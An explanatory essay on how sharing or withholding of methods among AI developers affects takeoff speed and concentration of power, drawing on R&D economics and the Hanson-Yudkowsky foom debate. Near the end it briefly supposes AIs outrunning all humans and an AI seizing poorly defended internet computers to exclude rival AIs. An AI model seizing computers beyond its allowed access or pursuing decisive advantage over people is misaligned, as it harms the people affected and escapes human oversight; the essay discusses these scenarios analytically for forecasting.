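# Whether competing AI developers share or withhold technical progress, and what this means for takeoff speed

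## What AI developers can share, and why it affects takeoff

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how much calendar time this takes. Many forecasters expect takeoff to be short by historical standards because AI systems can do AI research themselves. Once they do most of it, each improvement helps to produce the next, and years of progress might fit into months. Companies now plan around this prospect. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

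Forecasters measure takeoff speed as the time between two levels of AI capability, but they choose different levels. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measures from when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it can readily automate 100%. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. It ends with superintelligence, meaning an AI whose margin over the best humans is twice the best humans' margin over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. One of the model's authors, after adjusting its output by judgement, put the chance of getting from the first to the second within a year at 30%, and within three years at 60%.

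Takeoff can be local, with one project outgrowing all the others, or broad, with many advancing together, and either kind can be fast or slow. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases the broad picture as something like the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth across many projects that learn from one another through trade and theft. A six-month takeoff could be broad if every frontier developer (a company or state project that trains models at or near the best existing level) went through it together, and a ten-year takeoff could be local if one developer's lead widened throughout. People worry about local takeoff because the leading project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals.

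Whether early leads last is disputed. The research organisation RAND sets out two views: either rivals invest and imitate until the lead erodes, or the leader entrenches its position permanently. The outcome depends largely on diffusion, the spread of an advance from the developer that made it to others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses the same word for the speed at which AI transforms the economy. Diffusion in these two senses can proceed at very different rates. A training technique might reach every frontier laboratory in a month while hospitals wait years for the resulting products.

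### What there is to share, and how it spreads

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), treated openness as having several dimensions, since a developer can be open about its source code but closed about its data. Five things matter for rivals' progress.

Methods are the know-how behind a result, which includes the model's design, the training recipe and the code. This knowledge is non-rival, meaning a second lab can use an algorithm without limiting the first lab's use of it. Trained weights are the numbers that training produces. Whoever holds them can run the finished model and adapt it, but the weights contain no instructions for building its successor. A model's outputs go to every customer, and a competitor can train on them. Data is what the model learned from. The last item is a developer's knowledge of how capable its own best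 system is, which differs from the rest because it contains no technique.

A company can disclose this last item without revealing its methods, as OpenAI recently did. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI released internal measurements of log-perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models have gone below 0.8. OpenAI concedes in the post that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the figures also show an internal model ahead of the released ones. A rival can learn from the figures how far behind it is and that such scores are attainable, but very little about how to attain them.

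Advances travel between developers by at least six routes:

- **Publication:** researchers present papers, post preprints or release code, and anyone may build on them.
- **Sale:** a developer charges for access to its model, and rivals can buy that access too.
- **Licence:** a developer lets others use its code or weights on stated terms, most generously with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.
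- **Hiring:** staff and interns who change employers take ideas with them, a route that Bostrom counted as important.
- **Copying from outputs:** in distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information to detect unauthorised attempts, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.
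- **Theft:** a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents on AI hardware and software, as reported in The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

A spillover, in economics, is the part of one firm's research that benefits its rivals without payment. Published papers and paid licences are both forms of diffusion, but papers produce spillovers and licences mostly do not. Different routes also transfer different things. A new employee may bring methods but not weights, while distillation passes on some of a model's abilities without the training methods that produced them.

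Rivals can also make the same discovery independently, which closes the gap between them just as if it had spread from one to the other. How much sharing can add depends largely on how often this happens.

### Three labs

The effect is easiest to see with algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that let the same computing power produce a better model. Researchers usually measure it by how much less computing power a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies a threefold yearly gain from algorithms by gains of 1.5-fold from cheaper hardware and 2.5-fold from higher spending, for a total of about 11-fold a year, which it rounds down to ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year for the algorithmic gain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based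 on 231 language models, that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year.

A rounder, more cautious figure for algorithmic progress is a doubling of efficiency every year. If three labs with equal computing power each improve at that rate through their own research, and all keep their methods secret, the frontier also doubles in efficiency every year.

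If the developers pool everything, the result depends on overlap, the share of one developer's advances that its rivals find independently. With no overlap, and if their techniques work in combination, the gains multiply to 2 × 2 × 2, or 8-fold a year. With complete overlap, the gain stays at 2-fold.

Efficiency gains multiply instead of adding, so the middle case has to be calculated in logarithms. Suppose half of each lab's progress, in logarithms, is common to all three. Each lab's yearly doubling is then a factor of √2 (about 1.41) that all three found, multiplied by a factor of √2 that only that lab found. Pooling their progress combines the common factor with the three separate ones, which makes four factors of √2, or a 4-fold gain a year. In general, if a fraction *s* of each lab's progress is common to all three, the pool achieves 3 − 2*s* doublings a year.

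If takeoff required a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency, which is very nearly ten doublings, its length would vary as follows.

| Arrangement | Gain per year | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 2-fold | 10 |
| Pooling, complete overlap | 2-fold | 10 |
| Pooling, half overlap | 4-fold | 5 |
| Pooling, no overlap | 8-fold | 3.3 |

This calculation requires that the techniques combine, and some may not. Two labs may find different fixes for the same inefficiency, in which case using both helps little more than using one. The calculation counts such discoveries as overlap, even though the techniques have nothing in common.

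In the example so far, no lab has been ahead. Suppose instead that one lab finds 3-fold efficiency gains each year while the other two still find 2-fold gains. Under secrecy, its efficiency relative to the others grows by half every year, so it is 1.5 times as efficient after one year, 2.25 times after two and about 3.4 times after three. Under full sharing, all three labs use the same methods, so none has a lead.

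The lead can be expressed in time in two ways, which give different answers. After three years of secrecy, the leader has improved 27-fold and the others 8-fold. The calendar lag is about 13 months, because the leader passed the 8-fold mark that long ago. The catch-up time is about 21 months, which is how long the slower followers would need to reach 27-fold if the leader stopped. A lead can even grow by one measure and shrink by another. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) gives the example of two cars that owe 90% of their acceleration to the same tailwind. The distance between the cars grows slightly while the gap in clock time shrinks dramatically.

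Real developers fall between total secrecy and full sharing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this with a follower that advances by its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. When the model is applied to the 3-fold lab and a 2-fold rival, with both research speeds held constant, the lead eventually stops growing. It levels off at just under 2-fold if 5% of the gap (in logarithms) closes each month, and at about 1.4-fold if 10% does.

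However, the ceiling on the lead rises when research speeds up. If automation made both labs' own research ten times faster while the leak stayed at 5% a month, the ceiling would rise from about 2-fold to more than 800-fold. A takeoff might well end before the lead grew that large. Still, channels such as hiring and conference papers, which keep rivals close together at the present pace of research, could be far too slow to do so once AI systems do the research.

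### Two predictions that can move in opposite directions

Sharing affects both how fast the frontier moves and how much power one developer gains. In the example where the fastest lab advances 3-fold a year, full sharing raises the frontier's growth to 12-fold a year if the labs' discoveries don't overlap. It also removes the lead, so takeoff becomes both faster and broader. If the slower labs find nothing that the fastest has missed, sharing still removes the lead but leaves the frontier's growth at 3-fold. If developers stop publishing, forecasters should therefore expect a more local takeoff, and a slower one only to the extent that the developers' discoveries differ.

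Bostrom also thought openness would plausibly speed AI development somewhat and would make it less likely that one developer could monopolise the benefits. He did not regard the second effect as clearly good for safety. In a close race, a developer that pauses for six months to work on control may lose the lead to a less careful one.

The effect of sharing also depends on who is in the pool. Suppose the original three labs, at 2-fold a year each and with half overlap, share only among themselves, while a fourth lab doubles its efficiency each year alone. The pool improves 4-fold a year, so its advantage over the fourth lab doubles every year. Sharing has sped up the frontier and concentrated power in the pool, even though no member leads another. A full merger would concentrate power further, because one organisation would control everything the members know. Forethought's *Should There Be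 Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) found the effect of a merger on speed unclear, because combining computing power would speed up progress, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing approaches would slow it. Forethought was more confident that a merger would concentrate power.

Labs that share all their methods will still be unequal if their computing power differs. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, related the benchmark scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to training compute, release period and developer. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance differences. The compute behind the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while algorithmic progress common to the field contributed a 7.5-fold gain. Proprietary technique mattered more for smaller models,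 where some developers used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. On these figures, sharing methods would leave much of the gap between labs with more and less compute. It could even widen the gap, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements yield larger gains at larger scale, so publishing them would help the biggest developers most.

The 80–90% figure is uncertain because it rests mainly on one benchmark and uses a measure of compute based on a model's size and the text it trained on. Mowshowitz interprets the perplexity figures as showing that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to models that reason at length, which such a measure captures poorly. The study also doesn't measure the actual overlap between labs. Its "shared" component is whatever improved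 across the whole field from one period to the next, which includes both techniques that labs copied from each other and techniques that several of them found separately.

The three-lab arithmetic also holds each lab's effort fixed, but sharing is likely to change it. A lab whose rivals can immediately copy a discovery earns less from making it, and may spend less on research. Bostrom weighed this against several offsetting effects. Open labs duplicate less work. Copying takes time, so the originator keeps a head start even without secrecy. Firms also do research to understand other people's work, and able researchers prefer employers who let them publish. He concluded that a general rule requiring openness could speed or slow progress, but that one lab's voluntary openness about basic research would probably speed it.

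The example of three equal labs gives a sense of how large the loss of effort would have to be to cancel the gain from sharing. Suppose pooling halves each lab's own progress, to half a doubling a year. With no overlap in their work, the pool still improves about 2.8-fold a year, compared with 2-fold under secrecy. With half overlap it improves 2-fold, so sharing doesn't make the labs any faster. With complete overlap it improves only 1.4-fold, and a takeoff that would have lasted ten years under secrecy lasts twenty.

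## Economics before AI: when rivals trade know-how

Economists worked out many of the reasons rivals share or withhold research long before anyone asked about AI developers. The simplest argument for exchanging research comes from trade in ordinary goods.

### Gains from specialising

According to David Ricardo's 1817 theory of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Each should concentrate on the work for which it gives up the least other output. The economist Robin Hanson later applied the idea to AI projects.

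Suppose two labs, A and B, each have twelve months of research time. Both want advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Lab A needs one month for each pretraining advance and two for each reinforcement-learning advance, while Lab B needs six and three. Working alone, A might make four advances of each kind in a year, while B makes one in pretraining and two in reinforcement learning.

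A is faster at both tasks, but it gives up two pretraining advances for each reinforcement-learning advance it makes, while B gives up only half of one. So B should do only reinforcement learning, making four advances, and A should shift towards pretraining, making six advances there and three in reinforcement learning. The labs' combined output then rises from five to six advances in pretraining and from six to seven in reinforcement learning. If A gives B one pretraining advance and B gives A one reinforcement-learning advance, both end up better off than they were alone.

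| Arrangement | Lab A: pretraining + reinforcement learning | Lab B: pretraining + reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 4 + 4 | 1 + 2 |
| Specialise and swap one for one, if advances were goods | 5 + 4 | 1 + 3 |
| The same swap, with ideas | 6 + 4 | 1 + 4 |
| Specialise and pool everything | 6 + 7 | 6 + 7 |

The third row is better than the second because a lab that gives away an idea still has it. The table assumes that every advance is new and useful to the other lab. Specialising makes this more likely, since labs working on different problems overlap less. It also makes them dependent on each other. If A ended the arrangement, B would have no pretraining advances of its own and would need six months to make one. Rivals have more reason to fear being cut off than ordinary trading partners do.

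### Why ideas are harder to sell than goods

A firm that gives away an idea loses part of its lead. After specialising, A has nine advances and B has four. If A gives B one for nothing, A still has nine but B has five. If they pool everything, both have thirteen, so A has more than the eight it would have made alone but no longer leads. A gains from pooling if its income depends on how good its models are, but loses badly if its income depends only on their being better than B's.

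A could ask for money to make up for the lost lead, but knowledge is hard to sell. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that a buyer doesn't know what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it without paying. A lab selling a technique that cuts training costs by a fifth would have to convince the buyer that it works, and a convincing explanation might give the technique away. Arrow suggested that buyers might judge information by what similar information had been worth in the past. They would then pay too much for some ideas and turn down others they should have bought.

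The buyer can also pass the idea on. Because information costs little or nothing to reproduce, a single buyer can destroy the seller's monopoly. Without legal protection, the owner can securely profit only by using the information in its own business, even when other firms could make better use of it.

A patent helps with both problems, since an inventor who holds one can describe the invention before anyone pays. Arrow thought such protection would always be partial. Using information reveals some of it, and employees take more with them when they change firms. Knowledge that feeds into further research is the hardest to charge for. If one inventor finds that a metal resists heat, and another therefore tests related metals, the second owes something to the first, but no one could keep track of such debts under any workable patent law. For this reason, and because research is risky, Arrow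 expected private firms to invest too little in research, especially basic research.

When firms do manage to keep their findings secret, their rivals also have less information for choosing what to research next. Arrow argued that researchers should start with many lines of inquiry and drop the less promising ones as results come in, which requires each project to know what the others have found. The three-lab arithmetic omits this effect. Under secrecy, labs miss one another's techniques, and they may also spend months on an approach that a competitor has already abandoned.

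### Racing for a single prize

In a patent race, the first firm to make an invention collects the whole reward and the others get nothing. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, gave the standard model. Each firm pays for its research at the outset, and its spending buys a rate of success, *h*, which stays constant until somebody wins. If the prize is worth *V* on the day of discovery, the rivals' rates add up to *H*, and the interest rate is *i*, then a firm's expected return before research costs is

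*V* × *h* / (*h* + *H* + *i*).

Without the interest rate, the fraction would be the firm's chance of winning. Interest lowers the return because a prize that arrives later is worth less today. Loury found that when more firms enter the race, each spends less but the invention arrives sooner. The firms also tend to spend more than is best for society, because each ignores how its own spending reduces the others' chances.

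The firms in Loury's model don't exchange knowledge, but we can use his formula to work out what would happen if they did. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, with an interest rate of 10% a year. Each has a success rate of 0.2 a year, or about an 18% chance of succeeding in any one year, and a technique that would double the other's rate. The table gives one firm's expected return.

| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
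|---|---|---|
| Firm shares | 44.4 | 28.6 |
| Firm withholds | 57.1 | 40.0 |

Both firms do better if both share than if both withhold (44.4 against 40). But each firm does better by withholding, whatever its rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The gain from sharing is also small, even though sharing halves the expected wait for the invention, from 30 months to 15. Each firm still has an even chance of winning, so sharing only brings the prize sooner. Firms that didn't mind waiting would gain nothing.

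### When part of each firm's research leaks

Most industries are less extreme. Several firms sell the same product, and each learns something from its rivals' research whether or not the rivals want it to. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two such firms. Each unit of research a firm does cuts its own production cost by one dollar per item and its rival's by β dollars, where β is between zero and one. Doing *x* units of research costs γ*x*²/2 in total, so each unit costs more than the last. The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce, and the market price falls by *b* for every extra item sold.

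The second stage explains why the critical value of β is one half. A firm produces 2/(3*b*) more when its own cost falls by a dollar, and 1/(3*b*) less when its rival's cost falls by a dollar, because the rival expands. A unit of research by firm 1 therefore changes firm 2's output in proportion to 2β − 1. The research helps firm 2 through the leak but harms it by making firm 1 a stronger competitor, and the help outweighs the harm only if β is more than one half.

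A firm deciding alone considers only the effect on its own output, which is proportional to 2 − β. Firms that set their research levels jointly, while still competing for customers, add in the effect on the partner:

(2 − β) + (2β − 1) = 1 + β.

Call the relevant weight *m*. If *a* is the highest price that any customer would pay and *A* is the production cost before any research, both cases have the same solution:

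*x* = *m*(*a* − *A*) / (4.5*b*γ − *m*(1 + β)), where *m* = 2 − β for rivals and *m* = 1 + β for partners.

Firms that coordinate their research do more of it than they would separately when 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, which again means when β is above one half. Below one half, each firm's research harms the other more than it helps, so firms that coordinate agree to do less.

The table shows the results for *a* = 200, *A* = 100, *b* = 1 and γ = 2. The last two columns give the total cut in each firm's cost, including savings from what it learns from the other firm.

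| Leakage β | Research per firm, rivals | Research per firm, partners | Cost cut, rivals | Cost cut, partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6 | 12.5 | 28.6 | 12.5 |
| 0.2 | 26.3 | 15.9 | 31.6 | 19.0 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.8 | 17.5 | 31.3 | 31.6 | 56.3 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 40.0 | 28.6 | 80.0 |

Rival firms do less research as more of it leaks, a loss of effort that Bostrom weighed in the case of AI. At first, what firms learn from each other more than makes up for the lost effort. Their total progress peaks when half of each firm's research leaks, whatever the model's other values, and at full leakage it falls back to its level with no leakage. In this model, moderate leakage between uncoordinated labs speeds up progress at the frontier.

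In the 1988 model, firms coordinate only the amount of research they do, and the spillover β stays the same. A real research partnership would normally share results too. In an erratum to the paper, d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) noted that spillovers are higher among members of an agreement than between rivals, and that β could reach one in integrated laboratories. Two firms that start as rivals with β at 0.2 each cut their costs by 31.6. If they set research levels jointly but keep their methods secret, the reduction falls to 19. If they merge their laboratories, it rises to 80. An agreement between AI developers to coordinate research could therefore slow progress at the frontier or speed it up, depending on whether they also shared what they found.

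The model does not include a prize for being first or research that builds on earlier research, both of which matter in AI. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin called their analysis very partial.

### Ironmasters, mine owners and steelmakers

The economic historian Robert Allen gave the best-known account of rivals who shared know-how on purpose. Between 1850 and 1875, ironmakers in the Cleveland district of north-east England steadily built taller blast furnaces and blew hotter air into them, and both changes saved fuel. Few of them spent much on research, but they told their competitors how they had built their furnaces and how well the furnaces performed, so the next firm to build one could improve on them a little (Nuvolari 2001, *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*). Allen called this practice collective invention.

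Nuvolari found another case in the mines of Cornwall, where coal for the pumping engines was expensive because it had to come by sea from Wales. James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton held the patent on the most efficient engine until 1800. They charged mine owners a third of the fuel savings and refused to license the invention to Cornish engineers who had ideas for improving it. In the early nineteenth century, people in the district began exchanging know-how openly, which produced a sustained run of improvements. The mine owners had less to lose from this than Boulton and Watt did, because the owners made their money from copper and tin and used the engines only to keep the mines dry.

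The Cleveland ironmakers did sell the iron they made, and Allen found their openness puzzling because better furnaces everywhere should have pushed down its price. He considered several explanations. Firms may have wanted to show off their achievements, or been unable to keep designs secret. Some may have owned assets, such as local ore deposits, that became more valuable as furnaces improved.

Bessen and Nuvolari added in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* (2019) that sharing needn't reduce profits while an older technology is still in use. Suppose the old process costs $100 a ton to run, and the new one costs $70 plus $10 for equipment. If firms with the new process can't yet supply the whole market, the old producers keep the price at about $100, and the new ones earn $20 a ton. An innovator who cuts the running cost to $60 and shares the method with the other modern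 firms will earn $30 a ton, the same as if it had kept the method secret. In three nineteenth-century cases of sharing, Bessen and Nuvolari found that firms with the new technology earned high profits for a decade or more.

AI developers might be in a similar position if they sold work that people would otherwise do, but had too little computing power to replace all those people. Human wages would then keep the price of AI work up, and a developer would lose little by sharing a technique it had invented. That would no longer be true once there was enough computing power to do all the work, because developers would then compete with one another on price.

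Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, suspected that the Cleveland firms had been more selective than they seemed, perhaps publishing only what had lost its value and keeping the rest for firms that could offer something in return. He had seen this behaviour among American minimills, which make steel by melting scrap in electric furnaces. He interviewed managers at eleven firms: the four largest, six he picked at random, and Quanex, which others in the industry had pointed out as an exception. All except Quanex routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors.

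Typically, an engineer with a problem called someone he knew at another mill. The other engineer helped if the information wasn't vital to his own firm and the caller seemed likely to be useful later. Some mills trained competitors' workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Nobody kept a tally of favors, but managers insisted the exchange had to go both ways. Von Hippel had to rely on the firms' own reports of whether they traded know-how, though ten of them independently described much the same practice.

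The mills could keep secrets when they wanted to. One firm that was usually open kept a small rolling improvement to itself for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton on a shape that no other minimill could make. For comparison, ordinary wire rod cost minimills $284 a ton to produce in 1981. The advantage apparently ended when production staff explained the technique to a competitor at an industry meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

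To explain when trading pays, von Hippel split the profit from a piece of know-how into *R*, which a firm earns even if its trading partner has the know-how too, and Δ*R*, the extra profit from keeping it exclusive. If two firms each have a different piece, each earns *R* + Δ*R* without trading and 2*R* with trading, so trading pays when *R* is larger than Δ*R*. A firm that takes its partner's secret and gives nothing back earns still more, 2*R* + Δ*R*. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but a minimill that cheated could expect no help with its next problem.

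In von Hippel's view, Δ*R* is usually small because a competent engineer could work out most proprietary know-how, given time. Aerospace engineers told him and his students that they exchanged most know-how freely in normal times, stopped when a competition for an important government contract approached, and resumed after it was awarded. With a deadline near, competitors had no time to work out the know-how themselves, so exclusive knowledge was briefly worth much more. Quanex, which made specialty steels, said that secrecy was normal among specialty steel producers. In early interviews, von Hippel also found little or no trading among makers of powdered metals, so the minimills aren't typical of industry in general.

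### Waiting for a useful reply

Minimill engineers traded finished solutions. In research, an idea is often most valuable for the next idea it leads to. The economist Jeremy Stein modelled this case in 2008. In his model, two competing firms take turns in a conversation. A firm can think of the next idea only if it hears its rival's latest one, and then it succeeds with probability *p*. Each new idea cuts production costs by a fraction *d* of what the previous one saved. Each firm competes with its rival for a share *c* of its customers and has the rest to itself.

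A firm with a new idea can keep it and undercut its rival among the contested customers. If it speaks, it loses that advantage but may hear a further idea in reply, which would raise its profit on the customers that only it serves. Stein showed that the conversation continues as long as

*p* × *d* ≥ *c*.

In one of his examples, *p* is 0.5, *d* is 0.95 and *c* is 0.1. The left side is 0.475, so the firms keep talking. If they competed for half their customers instead of a tenth, they would stop.

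The exchange depends on each firm needing the other's last idea to produce its next one. Stein found that honest exchange would break down if a firm would have had its next idea anyway, because its rival could then mislead it without losing anything. AI could weaken this need, since a developer whose own systems can take an idea to the next step has less use for a competitor's reply, even if the competitor is as capable as ever.

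Firms also become less willing to share knowledge as it accumulates. Suppose two firms have exchanged ideas and one of them considers talking to a third. It would have to reveal everything the pair had worked out in the hope of getting one new idea back. With the figures above, it will do so only if the pair has developed six ideas or fewer. Rough ideas therefore spread widely, while the most developed ones stay with the few firms that produced them. If AI labs behave similarly, outsiders will hear many hints about new techniques but very little about complete training recipes.

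### What a winner-take-all race would remove

Sharing between rivals seems to last when they expect to keep dealing with each other, when each knows things the other needs, and when being first is worth only a little more than being second. A winner-takes-all race rules out the third condition by definition. In von Hippel's terms, almost all the profit from an advance becomes Δ*R*. In Stein's terms, *c* approaches one, and because *p* and *d* are both less than one, no reply can be valuable enough to keep the conversation going.

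Repeated dealing would disappear more gradually. The aerospace engineers went back to trading after a contract award, when exclusive knowledge was worth less again. After a race for a decisive strategic advantage, trading might not resume. The winner would no longer need its former rivals' help, so they could not punish it for having kept its last discoveries secret. If every lab could foresee when the race would end, each would withhold at the last exchange and would have little reason to share at the one before. They could keep sharing for longer if they were unsure when the race would end. A lab that expects the next advance to decide the race has the same reason to keep it secret whether or not it is right.

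Rivals in a race can still have complementary knowledge, which leaves one strong motive for sharing, among the labs that are behind. In the earlier patent race, with the same prize and interest rate, a leader with a success rate of 0.4 a year would have an expected return of 57.1, and two followers with rates of 0.1 would expect 14.3 each. If the followers exchange techniques that double their rates, each follower's return rises to 22.2 and the leader's falls to 44.4, so most of the followers' gain comes at the leader's expense. Cheating is also less tempting than it was for two equal firms, because a follower that took its partner's technique and gave nothing back would earn 25, only 2.8 more than by sharing. Von Hippel likewise expected some firms to trade within a club and shut out everyone else.

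On these numbers, a leader that stops sharing can still face followers that share with one another. This sharing cuts the expected wait for the invention from 20 months to 15 and the leader's chance of winning from two thirds to one half.

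## 2008 to 2011: Hanson and Yudkowsky on trade between AI projects

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for several weeks on their shared blog about whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Much of the argument depended on whether AI projects could trade what they learned. The two debated in person in 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, very fast rise in an AI's abilities.

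Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously, but they disagreed about how local the growth would be. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving tools. It keeps its main inventions to itself and uses each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. The closest real example Hanson knew of was the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson thought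 this was because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones. He argued that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users, and that UberTool would cut itself off from that community.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what was new about AI. An AI could improve the mind that does the inventing, whereas Engelbart's inventions didn't change his engineers' brains. This is an argument for a fast takeoff, but a local takeoff also requires the improvements to stay inside the project that made them, and Hanson pressed Yudkowsky to explain why they would.

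### Why improvements might stay in one project

Yudkowsky answered in a post of 3 December 2008. He started with content, meaning what an AI has learned rather than the program that learns it. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time, and each forms its own concept of it and builds further knowledge on that concept. Even if they run identical programs, neither can copy the other's knowledge directly, because each has stored it in terms of its own concepts. They would first have to work out which concepts correspond. This would be even harder if the AIs had different designs.

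The AI programs of 2008 fitted this account. A developer could get a database of chess games, but nobody sold knowledge that a new program could use directly. It was easier to supply raw examples and let the program learn from them. Cheaper computing would make this even easier, so Yudkowsky expected each project to keep training its own programs from raw examples.

Yudkowsky thought improvements to an AI's program would face the same barrier, since a change that suits one design may be useless in another. General insights would transfer more easily. But to use one, an AI would have to understand AI theory well enough to adapt the insight to its own design, and he thought an AI that could do this would already be able to improve itself. Takeoff would therefore start before there was much trade. He made an exception for AIs deliberately built to exchange knowledge within one family, and he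 doubted that the need for translation would delay superintelligences for long.

This part of the argument assumes the AIs do the trading. Human engineers also understand AI theory and can adapt an idea from one program to another long before any AI can.

Yudkowsky didn't think trade between AIs would save humanity even if it happened. People can't install a better algorithm in their brains, so they would be like a country that can't adopt any new technology. Comparative advantage wouldn't help them either if explaining a task to a human took more effort than the human's work was worth. A mind thinking thousands of times faster than a person would not spend what felt like a year explaining an idea in return for a slow and probably wrong answer. He told Hanson it was much easier to argue that AIs wouldn't outrun one another than to argue that they wouldn't all outrun humans. If they did all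 outrun humans, a broad takeoff could be as dangerous to people as a local one.

### Standards and accumulated content

Hanson replied three days later in a post called "Shared AI Wins". He argued that almost every technology starts out in a confusing variety of forms and then settles on one that later seems obvious. Early inventors, for example, tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Once people learn what works, popular designs become locked in because there are advantages to using what everyone else uses, and firms that stay with odd standards tend to end up on the margins. Hanson thought the variety that Yudkowsky saw at AI conferences was typical of visionaries, and that commercial developers try much harder to be compatible.

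Hanson also thought that a useful AI would need far more content than one project could produce. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He argued that cells, ecosystems and economies all need a good structure but also contain a vast number of accumulated details, so loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share improvements.

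In his closing post, Hanson traced the disagreement to the relative importance of architecture and content. He used "architecture" to mean a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" to mean its many small, modular ones. If AIs improve mainly by adding content, and most developers follow common standards, the AI industry as a whole might grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. To get far ahead, a single project would need a series of powerful architectural insights, each strong enough to lead it to the next. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would improve it a millionfold, and he thought even that was nowhere near enough.

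Yudkowsky expected fewer and larger insights than Hanson did. At Jane Street in 2011, he guessed that superhuman AI was about ten insights away, but acknowledged that one or two might be enough. Ten insights would each have to quadruple a system's effectiveness to produce Hanson's millionfold increase.

The two also disagreed in 2011 over how much human culture an AI would need. Yudkowsky argued that better brains had let humans overtake animals that had a head start of millions of years. Hanson replied that if a group of people with somewhat better brains were put in a forest, cut off from everyone else, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has accumulated so much more knowledge.

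The size of the insights that drive progress affects secrecy in two opposite ways. A big insight gives a large advantage to a developer that keeps it secret, but it may be short enough for one departing employee to pass on. Yudkowsky's picture is therefore most plausible if takeoff lasts only weeks, which leaves little time for a leak. A small improvement gives little advantage by itself, but a rival will miss most of these improvements even if a few leak. A closed developer with thousands of them could have a large and lasting lead, so progress in small steps makes takeoff broad only if the steps also spread to other developers.

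### What makes a technology race unequal

Before the main exchange, Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best firm in a race will outperform the others. The table shows those most relevant to sharing and to the number of insights.

| Factor | Effect on the best firm's lead | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Information leaks | Smaller | Rivals copy the best firm |
| Shared standards | Smaller | Rivals can understand and use what leaks |
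| Firms need inputs from one another | Smaller | A winner's suppliers gain too |
| Legal barriers to sharing | Larger | Firms cannot exchange information or parts |
| A few crucial design choices | Larger | One good choice is worth more |
| Past wins help a firm win again | Larger | Resources become more unequal |
| More competitors | Smaller over the second-best, larger over the average | The best of many is exceptional, but so is the runner-up |

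Leaks and standards reinforce each other. If two labs build their models the same way, a remark about training that one overhears from the other may save it months of work, while a lab with an unusual design might be unable to use it. Hanson thought information leaked much more easily by the time of farming and industry, partly because people shared more standards.

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added some of his own. One was how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability to compete, which he thought explained why human brains took over and Engelbart didn't. Another was how rewards are distributed, since rivals are less likely to share when the winner takes all. He also observed that several developers can use the same good design, but an AI that seized poorly defended computers on the internet could keep other AIs off them.

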